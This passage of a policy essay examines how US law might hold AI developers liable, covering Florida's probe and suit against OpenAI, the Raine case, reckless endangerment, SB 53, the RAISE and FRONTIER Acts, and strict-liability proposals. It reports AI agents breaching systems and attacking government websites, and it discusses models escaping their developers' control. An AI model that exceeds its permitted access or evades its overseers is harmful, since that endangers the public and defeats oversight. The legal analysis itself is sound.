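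In April 2026, PPC Land reported that the bill was in a Senate committee with a deadline of 24 April. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had already said that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability, and that Illinois would keep holding companies responsible for negligence.

### What is Florida investigating?

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

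Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have aided the crime. Florida treats someone who aids or counsels a crime as equally guilty, but the helper must intend the crime to happen, and nobody suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. ChatGPT isn't a person whose intentions a court could attribute to the company. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Uthmeier called the investigation "uncharted territory".

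A charge based on culpable negligence would fit the facts better. Florida's standard jury instructions describe this as reckless disregard for human life, and allow a conviction if the defendant should have known, even if it didn't, that its conduct was likely to cause death or great injury. Prosecutors would still need to identify a particular decision by OpenAI that made the shooting more likely. They have demanded the company's policies on users who threaten violence and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of who ran the company on three dates. Those documents could show whether OpenAI had a way to notice threats and who was responsible for it, so they may be more useful for a negligence charge than for the one Uthmeier described.

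OpenAI says it is not responsible for the shooting, Fortune (2026) reports. In a separate civil case, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The investigation was still going on in September, and there is no sign that prosecutors have charged anyone. On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests he is not confident that existing law covers OpenAI.

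### Could a court stop OpenAI from building new models?

Uthmeier has also sued OpenAI and Altman, and this civil case has moved much closer to the disputed risks. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims in the complaint of 1 June, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier relied on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved, including the Hugging Face breach and attempts to hack US government websites.

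To get such an order, Uthmeier doesn't have to prove that anyone was reckless. Florida courts consider whether the state will probably win its case, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, whether money could compensate for the harm later, and what is in the public interest. The experts' dispute would mostly affect the question of irreparable harm. Uthmeier has strong evidence that the agents get into other people's computers, but a judge may well doubt that it shows that a catastrophe is likely in the next few months.

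He also argued that the request is unusual because OpenAI has publicly endorsed what he wants, saying that its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but overstated, since Altman supported a slowdown by the whole industry and never offered to stop while his rivals continued. The court does not appear to have ruled.

### Why does the Raine case involve recklessness?

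*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a danger that hardly anyone disputes. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged their son and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. Ramakrishnan lists the suit among the first major batch of injury cases over general-purpose models.

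The parents could win compensation by proving that the company was negligent or that ChatGPT was a defective product. For punitive damages, California law requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable" conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. California courts have interpreted conscious disregard to mean that the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. A senior person at the company must also have taken part, approved of what happened or known about the danger beforehand, so an allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff would be very important.

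In October 2025, the family's lawyers changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. They alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam's death. If they can prove that executives made those changes knowing that suicidal teenagers used the product, they probably don't need to prove intentional misconduct, because conscious disregard would be enough.

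OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse argument is weak if OpenAI expected teenagers to use ChatGPT in this way. The warnings help OpenAI more, because by building them the company did something about the danger, though a jury would want to know why the conversations continued afterwards.

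California's test would be much harder to meet for a disputed catastrophe. When a product has hundreds of millions of users and makes some of them worse, somebody is almost certain to be hurt, so it is easy to show that harm was "probable". But a developer who sees a 1% chance that a model will escape doesn't think escape is probable, even if it would kill a million people. Plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that the meaning of "probable" depends on the size of the harm, as Colorado's Supreme Court decided about "substantial" in the skiing case.

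### Could prosecutors act before anyone is hurt?

Some people who fear an AI takeover want prosecutors to use reckless endangerment laws against developers now. A court can convict someone under these laws even if nobody dies, for example for firing a gun towards a crowd or knowingly putting bad steel in a bridge. AI companies have admitted that they may lose the ability to evaluate and safeguard what they build, which sounds at least as bad as using bad steel.

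Private negligence lawsuits can't address risky conduct that hasn't injured anyone. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that negligence law requires an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket, but nobody can sue her for negligence.

A prosecutor's first obstacle is that California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has no general crime of reckless endangerment. Other states have one, and their prosecutors could argue that the companies endanger residents there, but the laws vary. Texas requires that the defendant place someone in "imminent" danger, which would exclude a model that might become dangerous in two years. New York requires conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious injury. The Model Penal Code's version is easier to satisfy because it includes conduct that "may place" someone in danger.

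The prosecutor would then have to prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors would need to be sure that there was a substantial chance of catastrophe, but not that one was coming, just as they don't need to be sure that a revolver would have fired. If qualified experts testified that there was no such chance, an honest juror could easily have doubts. It is much easier to prove that bad steel is dangerous, because engineers can test it and bridges have collapsed before.

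Even a conviction might achieve little. Reckless endangerment is usually a misdemeanour, and a company can easily afford the fine. A court could also fine a developer for training one model without deciding what safeguards would make the next model lawful. Developers would reasonably complain that governments had encouraged them to build these systems and never told them it was a crime.

The most promising prosecution for recklessness would be narrow. Suppose a company's AI agents had already broken out of one test, and its engineers then ran a similar test with access to a hospital's network without fixing the problem. A prosecutor could describe the danger, identify the people at risk and prove that the company had been warned. The court wouldn't have to decide whether superintelligence is dangerous, so the case wouldn't produce the ruling that people who fear an AI takeover most want.

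### What do the laws in California and New York require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't use recklessness but requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possible causes include a model evading its developer's control, so a developer can't leave that risk out of its plan merely because it agrees with experts who doubt it.

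The law relies on disclosure, backed by fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not settle how large the disputed risk is or how much risk is too much, so a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, publishes this and follows its plan may fully comply. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That ban would apply to a developer who, like De Bernardinis in L'Aquila, told the public that experts saw no danger when they had said only that it was unlikely.

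SB 53 also makes recklessness easier to prove. If a company's published assessment describes how a model could escape, its executives can't easily say they never considered that risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts often treat a breach of a safety law as powerful evidence of negligence. Following the law usually doesn't prove that a company was careful unless the legislature has said that it does, which is roughly what the Illinois bill would do.

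The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The state could have sued a developer before any accident, and a judge would have had to decide which experts to believe about the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is easier to enforce than the earlier version, but it lets developers decide which risks are acceptable.

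### Could an independent auditor settle the dispute?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte, would take part of that decision away from the largest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to examine its safety work, including how it uses models internally. The organisation would report to the company and the government at least every six months.

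It would judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It wouldn't consider what the chief executive believed. The question is close to that of justification in a recklessness case, but somebody without a stake in the model would answer it before an accident, so hindsight couldn't distort the answer.

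The bill's test seems too weak, though, because it compares the risk with the benefits of the whole model. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society and has a 4% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected damage is $8 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer refused to buy a $10 million safeguard that would have halved the risk and prevented $4 billion in expected damage. A court that compared the safeguard's cost with its benefit would call that refusal grossly careless. Officials could fix this when they write the detailed rules, but fixing it in the bill would be better.

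Experts would still disagree about the probability. An auditor that puts it at 0.1% will approve this model when one that puts it at 10% would reject it, so companies would prefer to hire the first. The bill tries to counter this by requiring auditors to be independent of the industry. An auditor also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company failed to act on its advice. That should make auditors more careful about problems that will show up within a few years. The incentive is weaker for a rare catastrophe, because an auditor that ignores a 1% risk will usually never be found out.

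### What if fault didn't matter?

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The bill would make a developer strictly liable if its AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does more than $1 billion in damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own or behaved unexpectedly.

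The thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's bill closely resemble those in Illinois's SB 3444 but have the opposite effect. Once an accident kills 100 people, SB 3444 would require victims to prove more than negligence, while the institute's bill wouldn't require them to prove any fault. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds all the evidence about its training and safety decisions.

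This has a large advantage when the risk is disputed. In the case of the electricity agent, nobody would have to work out whether the risk had been 3% or zero. The families would only have to prove that the agent caused the deaths. The chief executive could still believe the sceptics, but his company would pay if they were wrong, so he would have a reason to find out who was right.

The bill's disadvantage is that it applies only after a catastrophe, which the company probably couldn't pay for, and doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

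### Would it be simpler to ban the activity?

A legislature could also forbid developers to build certain systems. Most countries take this approach to drunk driving. A driver over the legal limit is guilty even if she drives perfectly and sincerely believes that alcohol doesn't impair her. Legislators have already decided that the risk is too high, so courts don't have to estimate it in each case. Robinson wanted to keep clear rules of this kind, announced in advance, separate from questions of blame.

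If training a model above some size without a licence were a crime, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the developer knowingly trained it. The court would not have to settle the dispute between experts, because legislators would already have taken a side. But legislators know much less about superintelligence than about drunk driving, for which police have decades of accident records.

Lawmakers could instead decide what developers may do while the danger remains uncertain. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Under that rule, disagreement between experts keeps the ban in place, whereas in a criminal trial it favours the developer. This makes sense if the worst outcome is irreversible and delay does relatively little harm. If the sceptics are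 right, the ban could postpone large benefits for many years, and a few stubborn pessimists could prolong it indefinitely. A ban in one country also does little about developers elsewhere.

The table shows when each approach applies and who would have to estimate a disputed risk.

| Approach | When it applies | Who estimates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 3444 | After a mass harm | A court, which must also decide what the developer believed |
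| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Before and after release | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Before and after release | A licensed auditor, for the largest developers |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | After a catastrophe | The developer, who pays if it is wrong |
| Ban | Before anyone builds the system | The legislature |

### What do Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about?

Weil wants strict liability for advanced AI, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence combined with regulation. Both want developers to give more attention to catastrophic risks, and neither thinks victims should have to prove recklessness to get compensation. They disagree about whether judges should hold a developer liable if it seems to have been careful.

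Weil argues that strict liability is needed because victims often can't identify anything specific that the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan's main answer is that releasing an uncontrollable model can itself be negligent, but victims would still have to prove that negligence. He would therefore borrow a rule from cases about defective products. If a model does something very like a serious crime, or clearly fails to be as safe as people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would deal with much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence, but the victim would still get nothing if the jury decided that the developer had been careful.

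Ramakrishnan's case for negligence rests partly on benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, earns its developer $1 billion and causes $2 billion in harm even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it doesn't, and society misses out on a gain of $8 billion. Under negligence, a careful developer can release it. This argument is strong for ordinary products with a few bad side effects but weaker for a disputed catastrophe, because someone has to decide whether the expected harm is $2 billion or $200 billion. Under negligence, a developer may get to release the model by persuading a jury of the lower figure.

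They also differ over accidents too large for a company to pay for, where negligence has an advantage. Ramakrishnan's developer, for example, has $5 billion to lose and must choose between a $10 million safety programme that leaves a 1% risk and a $50 million one that leaves 0.5%.

| Safety programme | Programme plus expected payouts under strict liability | The same under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme |
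|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, the advanced programme frees it from liability altogether, so it chooses that one.

However, this works only if the company expects courts to require the advanced programme. If it thinks a court is as likely as not to side with the sceptics and accept the basic programme, the expected cost of that programme falls to $35 million, which makes it the cheaper choice again. The company would choose the advanced programme only if it thought a court was at least 80% likely to reject the basic one. Negligence therefore loses this advantage when experts dispute how large the risk is.

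Weil's solution is to let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, even if nobody was malicious or reckless. Suppose a model does $10 million in damage, and one in a thousand failures of that kind would cause a $200 billion disaster. The court would add $200 million to the damages, so the company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had money. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

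This is an ingenious way to make companies take uninsurable risks seriously, but the extra payment depends on the probability that experts dispute. If the chance is one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the payment falls from $200 million to $2 million. The $200 million award would also be twenty times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. And if the first serious loss-of-control accident is the catastrophe itself, there will be no earlier near misses to charge for.

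Judges could in theory apply strict liability to frontier AI without waiting for a legislature, since they already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives near homes. But van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges are reluctant to add activities to that list. Judges would also have to consider how large the risk is and whether reasonable care can reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering can keep AI under control, while others fear that nothing will. A court would therefore have to settle much of the scientific dispute before it could apply strict liability, even though the main attraction of strict liability is that it avoids that dispute. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

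Supporters of strict liability also say that it makes the best-informed party work out how to prevent accidents. Choi replies that this works only if developers know how to avoid the harm at a reasonable cost. If they don't, strict liability can only discourage them from building the system. Weil would be satisfied with that result for superintelligence, since he thinks a company that can't make something safe should bear the full cost of going ahead.

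Ramakrishnan also wants regulation because liability of either kind discourages developers from looking for dangers, and Weil may hold a similar view. According to PPC Land, Weil told Politico that if the government covered the most extreme AI losses without the kind of regulation it applies to nuclear power, it would be giving up on policy to reduce those risks. He also said that scientists have a fairly clear idea of what prevents nuclear disasters, but that there is no similar agreement about AI.
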